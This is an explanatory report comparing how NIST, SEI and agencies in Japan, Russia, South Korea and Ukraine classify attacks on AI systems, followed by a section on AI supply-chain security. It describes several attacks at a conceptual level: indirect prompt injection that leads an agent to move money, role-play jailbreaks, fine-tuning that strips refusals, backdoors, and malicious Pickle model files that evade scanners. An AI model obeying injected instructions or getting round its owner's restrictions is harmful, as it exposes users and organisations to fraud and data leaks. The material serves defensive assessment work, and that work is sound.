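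Agents are open to the same attacks, but the consequences can be worse because agents can take actions. An agent sends a prompt to a model, uses the output to choose and run a tool, and puts the tool's result into the next prompt. An instruction hidden in one result can therefore affect every later step. If the bank gave its assistant a tool for making payments, the hidden instruction could cause the assistant to move money as well as reveal a balance.

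The 2025 edition's section on agents is only two paragraphs long and describes research on their security as early-stage. An assessor will find how attackers can get into an agent, but little on how to examine a long chain of actions or several agents working together.

### The index of identifiers

The 2025 edition introduced an index that gives each class of attack an identifier. Evasion is NISTAML.022, for example, and indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015. The index has 23 classes under five headings, one for each of the four goals and one for supply-chain attacks. A test report can cite an identifier instead of a vaguer term such as "prompt attacks". Vassilev hopes the index will allow precise references and help companies build products that check compliance.

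These identifiers refer to kinds of attack, not to flaws in particular products. Ordinary software flaws have CVE numbers, such as CVE-2022-29216 for one in the machine-learning library TensorFlow. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) is a thought experiment about how vulnerability management might change if flaws in machine learning had identifiers too. Under NIST's index, if two banks found that their assistants obeyed hidden instructions, both would report NISTAML.015, even if the causes and repairs were completely different.

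The index also has some irregularities that matter to anyone who builds a checklist from it:

- NISTAML.018 is "prompt injection" in the index, but in the main text it stands beside the wider class of direct prompting attacks.
- The main text uses two identifiers, .016 and .017, that are missing from the index.
- Fine-tuning circumvention, which means training a model further to remove its refusals, has no identifier at all.
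- The number doesn't reliably show the goal. Prompt injection appears under all four goals with the same number, although .018 looks as if it belongs to availability.

In June 2025, NIST acknowledged an error on the first page of the index and left the correction for a future update.

### Limits of the protections

Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that most protections are used because they seem to work, and that new attacks may defeat them.

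Defences against evasion have the longest record of being broken. Researchers bypassed ten methods of detecting altered inputs in one study and thirteen defences in another. Three approaches have held up better. Adversarial training trains the model on altered examples with their correct labels. Randomised smoothing adds noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common answer. Formal verification proves mathematically that no change below a certain size can alter the result. The first two usually reduce accuracy, and the third requires too much computation for large models.

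Developers can defend against poisoning by removing suspicious examples before training, but this works less well when there are only a few. Backdoors are even harder to defend against because, without further assumptions, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. For example, a model might have learned that a green dot means "genuine" because a forger planted the dots, or because a real issuing office prints them.

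A similar theoretical result for prompts shows that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. Training can make such prompts harder to find, which is still worthwhile because it deters attackers with limited time. But a test in which no jailbreak succeeded shows only that the testers didn't find one, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers with more time, resources or luck might.

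They advise designing the rest of the system on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey an attacker. For the bank, this makes the account tool's access rule more valuable than another sentence in the system prompt. They don't advise on how much risk is acceptable, and they deliberately leave open how an organisation should decide whether to use a system.

### From the 2019 draft to the 2025 edition

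The classification began with NISTIR 8269, a draft titled *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, in which Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) divided the field into attacks, defences and consequences. They separated consequences from attacks because an attack's outcome also depends on the defences and may not be what the attacker intended. Most of the research they drew on concerned models that classify images, and the draft had no category for misuse.

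NIST never finalised that draft and replaced it in March 2023 with a new one by Oprea and Vassilev (2023), also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which was open for comment until the end of September. The final version, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024), came out in January 2024, although NIST calls it the 2023 edition. It covered large language models and chatbots. The March 2025 edition reorganised the part on generative AI, expanded the treatment of agents and supply chains, and added the index.

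In 2019, privacy violations were classified as a special case of confidentiality violations. By 2025, privacy had become the main category and included model confidentiality. Someone comparing test results based on different versions of the classification could mistake this change of labels for a change in the attacks.

NIST planned to update the guide every year, but its page for the 2025 edition shows no later one.

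### The hat and the security policy

The most fundamental criticism of the 2019 draft came from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. In SEI's *Comments on NIST IR 8269* (January 2020), Galyardt, Spring and VanHoudnos argued that a system can be secure only relative to a security policy, which states what needs protecting and from what.

One example is a camera system that counts people. At a locked door, it helps ensure nobody slips in behind a colleague who has used a badge and a PIN. In a pharmacy, the same model counts the customers in a queue so the company can plan staffing. The pharmacy's policy protects the count from outsiders and the customers' identities from everyone.

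Now suppose the model fails to notice people in winter hats. At the door, this is a security problem, because an intruder in a hat could follow an employee inside. In the pharmacy, the count is slightly wrong, but nobody gains access to anything the policy protects. Likewise, a hat designed to fool the camera causes a security violation at the door but only makes the system less reliable in the pharmacy.

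A feature that saves a picture of each person counted helps the guards at the door review what happened, but in the pharmacy it violates the policy by revealing customers' identities.

Under this argument, whether an act results in a security violation depends on the policy, not on whether the person acted deliberately. An employee's ordinary hat can cause a violation at the door without any attack, while the specially designed hat in the pharmacy can be a deliberate trick without causing a violation. SEI recommended an older internet definition of "attack" that requires both an intentional act and an attempt to violate the system's security policy. The 2019 draft required only an action against a learning system "to cause malfunction".

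The later editions partly address this. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as making a system perform badly against its intended objectives, so the definition now depends on the system's purpose. They define privacy attacks in terms of unauthorised access, and misuse in terms of the owner's restrictions, both of which depend on rules that someone has set. They also widened definitions that SEI had criticised as applying only to classification, so that poisoning, for instance, no longer has to cause wrong labels.

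But the 2025 definition and SEI's approach still classify the pharmacy case differently. The counter's intended objective is to count people, so a hat designed to hide a customer from it would be an integrity violation under the 2025 definition, but not a security violation under SEI's approach. The 2025 glossary has no entry for "security policy" or "attack".

SEI pointed out that an attacker could tamper with the benchmark data an organisation uses to check a model in operation, so that a failing model seems to work well. Neither the draft nor the 2025 index has a category for this attack.

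SEI's approach also has a drawback, because the owner of the door would learn very little from the pharmacy's tests if every organisation judged attacks only by its own policy. A common list lets testers reuse methods and compare results. An assessor can combine the two approaches by using NIST's classes to decide what to try and the organisation's policy to decide which successes count as security violations.

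### Attack or misuse?

Suppose the bank has set up its assistant never to recommend particular shares. A customer asks it to play a reckless stockbroker, and it names three companies to buy. Has the customer attacked the system or misused it?

Under NIST's definitions, the customer's role-play is a jailbreak, which is a type of attack, and its goal is to misuse the system. For misuse, Vassilev and colleagues require that someone deliberately circumvent a technical restriction set by the system's owner, and they count both system prompts and safety training as restrictions.

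The customer's misuse of the assistant is arguably an attack, because the customer deliberately defeated a protection and the same trick might have extracted the bank's confidential instructions. But nothing has been stolen or damaged, other customers still get correct answers, and the assistant works as well as before. This is a good reason to treat misuse as a separate goal, since the harm often falls on people outside the system.

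The definition also excludes some harmful behaviour. A customer who asks for a polite letter and then uses it to defraud a neighbour has misused the assistant but not attacked it, because they did not bypass any restriction. The same applies to a customer who asks for share tips when the bank forbids them in its terms of service but has no technical measure to prevent them.

Public models are harder to classify. Someone can download one and train it further on their own computer until it stops refusing requests. NIST treats this as an attack called fine-tuning circumvention, but it's unclear who owns the system. The developer set the restrictions, while the user runs the copy and may see the change as adjusting their own software. SEI's approach clarifies the disagreement, since under it the act violates the developer's policy but not the user's.

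An assessor therefore has to include the owner's rules in any test for jailbreaks. If a second bank allowed its assistant to recommend shares, the stockbroker prompt would count as a successful attack at the first bank and normal use at the second, even if both assistants gave the same answer.

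## How Japan, Russia, South Korea and Ukraine classify attacks

NIST sorts attacks mainly by what the attacker wants. Agencies in Japan, Russia, South Korea and Ukraine have published their own lists, which contain many of the same attacks in a different order. The order affects what an assessor looks for first and what is easy to miss.

### The documents and their legal force

All of these documents are guidance. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body founded in February 2024, issued an overview of known attacks. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) extended it in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide for developers and security staff who don't specialise in AI. They impose no requirements and don't claim that the guide is complete.

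The Bank of Russia published recommendations for financial firms and payment companies on 16 June 2026. This was the bank's first document to set out AI risks, attack tactics and protections systematically.

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT published its AI Security Guidance for developers, service providers and users on 10 December 2025. According to MLex's *South Korea publishes AI security guidance, focusing on cyberthreats* (2025), the ministry found that earlier guidance dealt mostly with reliable and ethical output and lacked detailed standards for defending against outside attackers. In July 2026 the ministry and the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) added a manual on responding to threats. KISA is revising the 2025 guidance to cover autonomous agents and AI that controls physical equipment. According to 김's *KISA, 자율 AI 에이전트 대상 보안 가이드 2.0 개발* (2026), it has not said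 when the new version will appear or whether it will be binding.

Ukraine's State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection (SSSCIP) states that its recommendations are voluntary and are not a legal act, and that organisations may adapt the list of threats to their own systems. The text leaves the number and date of the approving order blank, but it cites a government resolution of 26 November 2025, so it can't be older than that.

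### Ordering by mechanism and point of entry

Kiribuchi and colleagues collected attacks from NIST's guide, other frameworks and recent research. They marked each attack on a diagram of a typical AI system, then grouped those that worked in similar ways at similar points in the system. The upper part of the diagram shows developers training a model on datasets. The lower part shows an application that passes users' questions to the trained model, looks up documents and calls other programs. Data also flow from the lower part back to the upper, because some organisations retrain their models on data from daily use.

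Eleven attacks are lettered A to K. A separate list covers eleven impacts, which are the effects an attack can have.

| Attack | Where it enters | Possible impacts |
|---|---|---|
| A: Model extraction | Queries | Leak of the model |
| B: Gathering information about training data | Queries, sometimes the model's internals | Leak of training data |
| C: Model poisoning | The model or its training program | Leak of training data, false explanations, wasted computation |
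| D: Data poisoning | Training data | Malfunction, leak of training data |
| E: Evasion | Inputs | Malfunction, false explanations |
| F: Energy-latency | Inputs | Wasted computation |
| G: Prompt stealing | Outputs | Leak of a user's input |
| H: Prompt injection | Inputs, or sources the system reads | Three kinds of leak, corrupted data, bypassed safeguards, system compromise |
| I: Code injection | A model file | System compromise |
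| J: Adversarial fine-tuning | The fine-tuning function or the model's internals | Bypassed safeguards, leak of training data |
| K: Rowhammer | Physical memory | Leak of the model, malfunction |

In prompt stealing, an attacker works out the text prompt used to generate an AI picture, which can be worth money because people sell good prompts. In code injection, someone hides a program in a model file, and it runs when the victim loads the file. A "false explanation" attack manipulates a tool that shows why a model reached its result. For instance, the bank's card checker might highlight the parts of a photo that influenced it most. An attacker who can move the highlighting could lead an employee to trust a wrong decision.

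The separation of attacks from impacts responds to NIST's classification, which Kiribuchi and colleagues criticize for describing the same technique again under each goal. Model poisoning, for example, has three identifiers, and they consider indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) and "misaligned outputs" (NISTAML.027) to be two descriptions of one attack. For the same reason, they prefer the term "prompt injection", which names a mechanism, to "jailbreak", which names a result.

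This approach means each attack needs only one description and one set of tests, but overlaps still appear in the links between attacks and impacts. Prompt injection, for example, leads to six of the eleven impacts. A reverse-lookup table lets an assessor start from an impact and find the attacks behind it, but it is less complete than the guide's main table. For leaked training data, it lists only attack B, whereas the main table also lists C, D and J. An assessor worried about such a leak should therefore check both tables.

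Another weakness is that the guide's comparison with NIST treats adversarial fine-tuning as missing from NIST's report. The report discusses the technique as fine-tuning circumvention but gives it no identifier.

Like NIST, Kiribuchi and colleagues leave out conventional break-ins because they assume ordinary cybersecurity is already in place. Federated learning doesn't fit their diagram and would need a separate analysis.

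South Korea's manual of July 2026 also sorts threats largely by the part of the system concerned. Its five classes cover threats related to data, models, agents, the supply chain and high-performance models, according to 방 (2026) in *"AI 보안위협 이렇게 대응하세요"...과기정통부, 매뉴얼 발간*. The class for agents is useful because NIST's guide has little on them. But the classes can overlap. For example, a poisoned model that the bank downloaded could count as a model threat or a supply-chain threat. The manual also includes threat scenarios for eight sectors, including finance, medicine and telecommunications, so a bank and a hospital can start from examples from their own sectors.

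A December 2025 report by an expert group of Japan's communications ministry (総務省) sorts attacks on image-recognition models by what the attacker needs. Some attacks require only an input, some require tampering with data beforehand, and others require analysing many inputs and outputs. This helps in estimating how likely an attack is, since any customer can send the bank's card checker a photo but few can tamper with its training data.

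The ministry groups protections by who should carry them out. 総務省's *AI のセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン 別添（付属資料）* (2026), an annex to its guideline on technical measures, assigns safety training to the model's developer. It makes providers of AI services responsible for system prompts and for checking inputs, outputs and any outside data the model uses. For the loan assistant, the supplier would do the safety training and the bank would handle the system prompts and checks.

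### Ordering by threat and method

The Bank of Russia lists eight threats, meaning things that could go wrong, and eight methods of causing them. An annex links the threats to the methods and adds protections. The table shows one example of a protection for each threat.

| Threat | Methods | One of the protections |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong conclusions from distorted inputs | Fuzzing, adversarial attacks | Training that makes the model more robust |
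| Poisoning of training data | Poisoning, backdoors | Checking and cleaning datasets |
| Disclosure of information about the model | Fuzzing, data extraction, injection | Penetration testing |
| Theft of training data | Fuzzing, data extraction, injection | Anonymising personal data |
| Modification of the model | Backdoors, changes to the training algorithm | Integrity checks on the model and code |
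| Denial of service | "Sponge" attacks, fuzzing | Limits on requests |
| Manipulation of the model's behaviour | Injection | Checking inputs and outputs |
| Substitution of the model | Direct access to the model | Monitoring how the model behaves |

Fuzzing means sending a system many varied inputs to find weaknesses. It is listed under four threats because, as the Bank of Russia notes, it can be a step towards a more harmful attack. The annex lists none of the eight methods under substitution. It states only that the attacker needs direct access to the model, so testers have no technique to try.

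Another annex assigns each threat to stages of a system's life, from preparing data to operation. Five threats belong to a single stage, while theft of training data, modification and substitution each belong to two. This helps a bank that rents a finished model separate the threats it can deal with itself from those it has to raise with its supplier.

The SSSCIP uses a simpler arrangement, with seven threats: supply-chain attacks, data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, prompt injection, model inversion (recovering training data or facts about the model) and model theft. For each threat, it describes how an attack might proceed and then lists protections. Readers can find everything about a threat in one place, but access control and monitoring are repeated under many of the threats.

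The SSSCIP recommends federated learning as a defence against model poisoning, even though its own model poisoning scenario lists federated learning as a setting where attackers can access the training process. Federated learning can keep participants' data confidential, but adopting it purely as a defence against poisoning could make the problem worse.

### Ordering by sequence of steps

In its first annex, the Bank of Russia describes an attack as a series of tactics, each with techniques for achieving it:

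1. Gather information about the system, for example from public code or from the model's own answers.
2. Gain first access, for example through a compromised supplier or a poisoned dataset published for others to use.
3. Introduce malicious software and run it.
4. Keep access, for example by changing the training algorithm.
5. Collect and remove information that is useful for the next steps.
6. Do the damage, for example by copying the model, fooling it or overloading it.

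Ordinary cybersecurity has used this pattern for years. The American non-profit MITRE applied it to AI in ATLAS, a public knowledge base that connects tactics and techniques with real cases. Kiribuchi and colleagues value ATLAS for its practical detail, but found no entry for five of the attacks or subtypes they list, including prompt stealing and Rowhammer.

A planted brochure shows where such a sequence helps and where it fits badly. An outsider asks the bank's assistant a few harmless questions, notices that it repeats sentences from brochures, and then gets a false brochure into the store through a partner firm. The bank could have interrupted the attack at either point, by making answers less revealing or by restricting who adds documents. But the third tactic fits badly, because a brochure isn't software and no program has to run. The annex itself uses the idea of software loosely,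 since its techniques include altering, adding and deleting training examples, each listed twice, although none of these requires a malicious program.

### What each order helps an assessor do

Grouping attacks by the attacker's goal suits the people who decide what the bank most needs to prevent. If management worries more about leaked balances than slow service, an assessor can start with NIST's privacy attacks and leave energy-latency attacks for later. But prompt injection also comes up under the other goals, so two testers working on different goals may both run the same test.

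Classifying attacks by point of entry lets engineers go through a diagram and ask who could put something in at each point. This is a good way to find neglected entry points, such as the upload page for brochures, and to give each one an owner. It doesn't show which entry point matters most, so the assessor also needs the links to impacts or the bank's own estimate of the harm.

Describing an attack as a sequence of steps is most useful to staff who monitor a running system or investigate an incident. If they find a strange document in the document store, they can look for the earlier questions the attacker used to prepare and watch for what the attacker may try next. The sequence adds little when an attack has only one step, such as a customer typing a jailbreak into the chat.

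Kiribuchi and colleagues partly combine two of these orders. In their diagram of impacts, dashed arrows mark results that make further attacks easier. For example, a leaked model helps an attacker prepare evasion attacks, and a compromised system enables almost any further attack, including conventional ones.

### One false document in five lists

Suppose someone plants a brochure in the assistant's document store, and the brochure lists the interest rate on a home loan as 4 percent when the bank charges 7. A customer asks about the loan, the search program finds the brochure, and the assistant quotes the wrong rate.

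The brochure could contain either the false figure or a hidden instruction to quote 4 percent for every home loan. The customer gets the same answer in both cases, but the lists treat the two versions differently.

| List | False figure only | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Closest to misaligned outputs (.027) | Indirect prompt injection (.015) and misaligned outputs (.027) |
| Kiribuchi and colleagues | Prompt injection (H), in a broad sense | Prompt injection (H) |
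| Bank of Russia | Adversarial attack, loosely | Injection, under manipulation of behaviour |
| South Korea, 2026 manual | Probably a data threat | Data threat, or agent threat if the assistant acts on it |
| SSSCIP | No clear class | Prompt injection |

In most of the lists, poisoning concerns training data. The model was not trained on this brochure, so the false figure does not fit that definition, although many people would call it data poisoning. Kiribuchi and colleagues can put it under H because their indirect form of prompt injection includes tampering with sources that the system reads. They also match H with ATLAS's entry for poisoning a retrieval store. However, they define prompt injection in general as embedding malicious instructions, and a wrong percentage is not an instruction.

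The Bank of Russia's definitions allow more than one classification. The Bank describes adversarial attacks as feeding a model distorted inputs to get wrong conclusions, and a retrieved brochure is an input. But in its list of techniques, it describes these attacks as adding specially prepared noise, which is very different from a printed false rate. It also defines a "poisoned" dataset as any deliberately altered dataset whose use disrupts the model. The document store might meet that definition, although the Bank limits the threat of poisoning to training and test data.

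How the bank classifies the attack affects which protections it adopts. Against injection, the Bank of Russia recommends checking inputs and outputs for unwanted expressions and malicious instructions. A brochure with a wrong number would pass these checks. Verifying where data came from and recording every change could catch the error, but the Bank of Russia recommends these measures for training and test datasets. A bank that followed the table literally could protect its training data well and leave the store unprotected, so it should apply these measures to the store too.

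The Japanese reverse lookup can also lead an assessor to miss an attack. An assessor who regards a wrong loan rate as a malfunction will find data poisoning, evasion and Rowhammer, but not prompt injection. Prompt injection does appear if the assessor instead regards the planted brochure as corruption of internal data.

The right class can also change over time. If the bank later fine-tuned a model on the contents of the store, the same brochure would become training data, and all five lists would cover it as poisoning or a data threat.

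### Costly inputs and altered memory

Suppose an ordinary question to the assistant takes two seconds of computing and one designed to use a lot of computing takes sixty. A thousand of these attack questions use as much computing as 30,000 ordinary ones, but they take up only 2 percent of a daily quota of 50,000 requests, so the attack would barely show in a quota that counts requests.

NIST and the English version of the Japanese guide use the term "energy-latency attack" for inputs that make an AI system use excessive time or energy. In the Japanese version, *AI システムを守る*, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu call it a sponge attack, as does the Bank of Russia, so readers could mistake the two names for two different attacks. The Japanese guide recommends stopping any request that exceeds a set limit on time or energy, or switching to simpler processing. The Bank of Russia recommends limiting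 the number, frequency and size of requests, which protects against a flood of requests but not against a short request that triggers a very long computation.

The SSSCIP has no class for denial of service. But it recommends limiting the length and complexity of prompts to protect against prompt injection, and limiting the speed and volume of outputs to protect against model theft. A Ukrainian operator that followed both recommendations would also have some defence against inputs that use excessive computation, even if it had not listed them as a threat.

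Faults in memory are harder to classify. A Rowhammer attack exploits the closely packed rows in which memory chips store data. If a program accesses one row repeatedly, electrical interference can flip bits in the neighbouring rows, which may hold a model's weights.

Flipping a single bit of a weight can greatly change a model's output. The usual 32-bit format stores the weight 0.5 as a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into 2¹²⁷, a 39-digit number that can overwhelm everything else the model computes. The file on the disk remains unchanged, so checking its hash would not detect the flip.

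Kiribuchi and colleagues describe research in which such bit flips helped attackers extract part of a model's weights and copy the model, and other research in which flips in the running code made a model much less accurate. When they matched their list with NIST's, the only counterpart they found for Rowhammer was model extraction, which covers stealing the weights but not altering them. NIST's model poisoning also involves changing parameters, but it happens during training, while Rowhammer targets a model in use.

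An assessor using the Bank of Russia's or the SSSCIP's document could reasonably conclude that its list of threats excludes faults in memory. The Bank of Russia lists a threat called "modification of the model", but the methods it gives are backdoors and changes to the training algorithm. Two of the SSSCIP's threats come close to covering memory faults. Its supply-chain threat includes compromised hardware, with malicious components as the example, and its model poisoning threat includes parameters changed during training.

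For the bank's rented assistant, the risk is mainly the supplier's, because the attacker needs access to the memory of the machine that runs the model. Memory bits also sometimes flip by chance, which causes the same damage without an attacker.

### Failures without an attacker

The assistant could quote 4 percent even if nobody had planted anything. It might hallucinate the figure, which means producing output that looks plausible but is wrong. Or it might take the figure from a genuine brochure that the bank forgot to remove when its rates rose.

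A related problem is data drift, a change in data over time that makes a model less accurate. If a country introduces a new identity card, the bank's card checker may begin to reject genuine customers because it was trained on the old design, even though the model and its files have not changed.

| Failure | NIST | Kiribuchi and colleagues | Bank of Russia | SSSCIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly inputs | Energy-latency (.014) | F | Sponge attack | No class |
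| Altered weights in memory | No clear class | K | Modification of the model, without a matching method | Two partial fits |
| Hallucination | No class | No class | A risk, not a threat | No class; checks on wrong answers |
| Data drift | No class | No class | A risk, not a threat | No class; retraining and data checks |

The gaps in NIST and the Japanese guide are deliberate, since both cover only attacks. The Bank of Russia defines hallucination and drift and tells firms to consider them as risks, but attributes them to security threats that have materialised. This is sometimes true, because poisoned data can make a model produce nonsense. However, the Bank of Russia's definition of drift requires only that data change over time, which can happen without a security threat. A firm that built its threat model from the eight threats alone would have no entry for drift caused by an ordinary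 change, such as the introduction of a new identity card.

Ukraine's SSSCIP covers quality before it turns to threats. It recommends measuring the share of wrong answers, setting how long data count as current, and comparing the training data with the system's answers. It also advises retraining models periodically so that they don't deteriorate, and warns of bias in foreign products that haven't been adapted to Ukrainian conditions. Quality checks like these can reveal attacks as well as accidents.

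An investigator at the bank can't tell from the wrong answer alone which kind of failure occurred. If the bank logs the passages that the search program retrieved, the investigator can check them for the 4 percent figure. If none of them contains it, the model probably invented the number. If one does, the record of who added the brochure, and when, can help distinguish an old document from a planted one. Without those logs, the bank might report an attack that never happened or treat a real one as a glitch.

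Under SEI's approach, the cause would matter less, because all three wrong answers could violate a security policy that protected the accuracy of the bank's loan terms.

Some protections can catch an error whatever caused it. The Bank of Russia recommends that a person check the result of an automated operation, and be able to change it, in critical processes such as payments where a firm has rated the security risk as high. An employee who compared each loan offer with the current price list would catch the 4 percent rate whether it came from an attacker, an old brochure or the model itself.

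## Supply-chain attacks and the record of components

A supply-chain attack is an attack through a component that comes from someone else, such as a dataset, a pre-trained model, a library or a service. Besides the rented model, the bank's loan assistant probably depends on dozens of free libraries written by people nobody at the bank has met.

### Route and effect

"Supply-chain attack" refers to the route an attacker takes and "poisoning" to what the attacker does to the data or the model, so a single event can be one or both.

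| | Through someone else's component | By another route |
|---|---|---|
| **Poisoning** | The bank downloads a model with a backdoor | A bank employee adds false examples to the bank's own training data |
| **No poisoning** | A model file installs malware when the bank loads it, although the model answers correctly | An outsider guesses the password for the account tool |

The label can also depend on who reports the event. If an engineer at the supplier plants a backdoor in the supplier's own model, the supplier would report poisoning by an insider. For the bank, it is also a supply-chain attack.

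NIST's index mixes two kinds of category by listing supply-chain attacks (NISTAML.05) alongside the attacker's four goals. The only attack under .05 is model poisoning (.051), which also appears under availability as .011 and under integrity as .026. Vassilev and colleagues' chapter on supply chains also covers poisoned datasets, but the index does not list them under .05.

### Five routes into a system

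On 5 March 2026, South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) announced joint guidance on AI supply-chain risks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) had first published the guidance in October 2025. According to Asia Business Daily's *NIS and Overseas Cybersecurity Agencies Announce AI Supply Chain Risks*, the Directorate drafted it out of concern about hidden backdoors and asked the NIS to take part. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States also back the March revision. Its main additions cover risk management, the quarantine of outside data and performance tests for models, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). The guidance is advisory, and organisations choose their own priorities.

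The guidance's five areas match the five examples of supply-chain compromise in the Bank of Russia's recommendations. The last column of the table lists the NIST identifiers the guidance gives for poisoning or malware in each area.

| Route | Example at the bank | One protection | NIST identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The supplier trains on a public dataset with planted examples | Testing on an isolated system before use | .012, .013, .021, .023, .024 |
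| Model | A downloaded model contains a backdoor or malware | Safe file formats | .011, .026, .051; "part of" .05 for malware |
| Software | A developer mistypes a library's name and installs a malicious one with a similar name | A list of software components | None |
| Infrastructure and hardware | Someone has tampered with the firmware of an AI chip | Signed firmware | None |
| Outside services | Intruders at the supplier read the bank's conversation logs | Audit rights in the contract | None |

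A tester who reported results only by NIST identifier would therefore have no code for a compromised library. Yet the clearest case in the guidance involves one. In 2024, attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it also unknowingly installed malware that mined cryptocurrency. On poisoned training data, the Australian Signals Directorate cites research that found several victims, but it doesn't name them or say how many there were.

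The Bank of Russia also counts careless mistakes by a supplier's staff as a risk, so not every supply-chain failure is an attack. It warns that the damage can spread to other organisations further along the chain. If a partner firm used a commercial bank's assistant on its own website, that bank would be a supplier too.

### Provenance, hashes and signatures

Before putting a downloaded model to use, the bank could take five steps:

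1. Record its provenance, meaning who made it, from what, and who has changed it since.
2. Check that the file is the one the developer released.
3. Scan the file for malicious code on an isolated machine.
4. Test how the model behaves, and enter the approved version in a register.
5. Add the model to a bill of materials, and update the entry with every new version.

A published hash is enough for the second step only if the bank can trust the page that publishes it. An attacker who takes over the download page can replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature solves this problem because making one requires a secret key, which the developer can store elsewhere.

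RSA, a common signature method, works even with tiny numbers. Suppose the developer publishes the numbers 33 and 3, keeps the number 7 secret, and has a file whose hash is 4. To sign the file, the developer computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The bank computes 16³ = 4,096 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. This matches the hash of the bank's copy.

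If someone changed the file so that its hash became 5, the signature would still give 4, and the bank would reject the file. A forger would need the secret number 7. Anyone can work out the 7 by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real keys use numbers with hundreds of digits.

A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that neither a signature nor a matching hash can detect changes made before publication. More thorough methods, which would record every change to a dataset since its creation, are still in development.

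The guidance also suggests reproducible builds, in which a developer releases the parts and build instructions, and users assemble the product themselves and compare checksums. This is practical for a software library, but few banks could afford to repeat the training of a large language model.

### Scanning model files

Some model files can run an attacker's commands on the computer that loads them. Python's Pickle format stores a model as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. An attacker can add one instruction that fetches the function for running operating system commands and another that calls it with a command of the attacker's choice. The command runs while the file is loading.

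Formats such as Safetensors and GGUF hold only data in a fixed layout. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends secure formats wherever possible and sees few significant drawbacks, but many developers still use Pickle. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and found 9,544 Pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3 percent).

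That count leaves out older repositories, which may still be in heavy use. *PickleBall* (2025), a study of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, found that 21 percent of the models existed only in Pickle format. Users downloaded Pickle-only models more than 400 million times a month.

A scanner reads a file without running it and flags suspicious instructions. Hugging Face uses one called PickleScan, which wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1 percent) in tests by Qin and colleagues. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the models in the researchers' survey "unsafe". PickleScan and two other scanners flagged every file in this group, and the researchers counted these as false alarms. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore warnings.

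Scanners also miss attacks. Python keeps a table of numbered shortcuts to functions. A malicious file can first change the table and then call a function by its number, so the function's name never appears where scanners check for it. One scanner, ModelScan, missed every attack of this kind, while the stricter PickleScan caught them all. When attackers packaged the instructions in an unusual way, none of the three scanners could read the files.

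The researchers' scanner, DITTO, steps through the instructions without executing the dangerous ones, then analyzes what each function is for. It caught all 92 malicious models in their test and wrongly flagged about 0.7 percent of the 959 harmless ones. The researchers built both the scanner and the test, so the scanner may do worse against attackers who have studied it.

Another option is a restricted loader, which runs only instructions on an approved list. The one in *PickleBall* refused to load 51 of 252 harmless models. Neither kind of tool would find a backdoor learned during training, because such a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers in the weights.

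### What India asks an AIBOM to contain

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program. The idea comes from manufacturing, and according to *TAIBOM* (2025), a US government agency formalised it for software in 2018. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds the models and datasets.

The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team, a government agency known as CERT-In, specified the contents in version 2.0 of its guidelines, dated 9 July 2025. CERT-In's *Technical Guidelines on SBOM* (2025) set out 19 minimum elements:

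- **Identity:** the model's name, version, type, developer and licence.
- **Construction:** software dependencies, models and algorithms, the source of the data, the datasets, and hardware.
- **Use:** input, output, intended use, uses to avoid, performance and environmental impact.
- **Security:** encryption and access controls, known vulnerabilities, and attestations, which are digital signatures.

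The supplier should write the list in a standard machine-readable format, such as SPDX or CycloneDX. A government buyer should then make an internal AIBOM based on the supplier's, and its security team should use this when looking for vulnerabilities.

When someone discovers a flaw in a component, the supplier should also issue a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) document, which gives the product one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. This spares buyers from replacing a component whose flaw can't do harm in their product.

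CERT-In writes in its guidelines that suppliers to the government "must" provide an AIBOM. But the law firm AZB & Partners, in *CERT-In's New BOM Guidelines* (2025), reads the guidelines as voluntary, though likely to influence procurement and contracts. In May 2026 CERT-In recommended AIBOMs again in its *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026). The blueprint suggests dealing with a flaw within 12 hours, where feasible, if attackers are already exploiting it in an internet-facing system. A bank could easily miss that deadline if it first had to find out which of its systems contain the flawed library.

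The 19 elements leave some gaps. The signature may cover "the model or AIBOM", so a supplier could sign only the list, which would prove who wrote it but wouldn't tie it to a particular file of weights. No element covers system prompts, document stores or the tools an assistant can call. The guidelines recommend tracking a model's earlier versions and its retraining only as good practice, although either could introduce a backdoor.

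Many developers don't publish the information that an AIBOM needs. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an automatic tool to generate AIBOMs for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, and the best was 68.7.

| Information | Share of AIBOMs that contain it |
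|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Assessment of safety risks | 9.76% |
| Meaningful description | 0.22% |

Even these scores are inflated. Nearly every AIBOM had a description, but all except 211 of the descriptions were only placeholder text. Every AIBOM also received 20 points for containing the fields that the file format requires.

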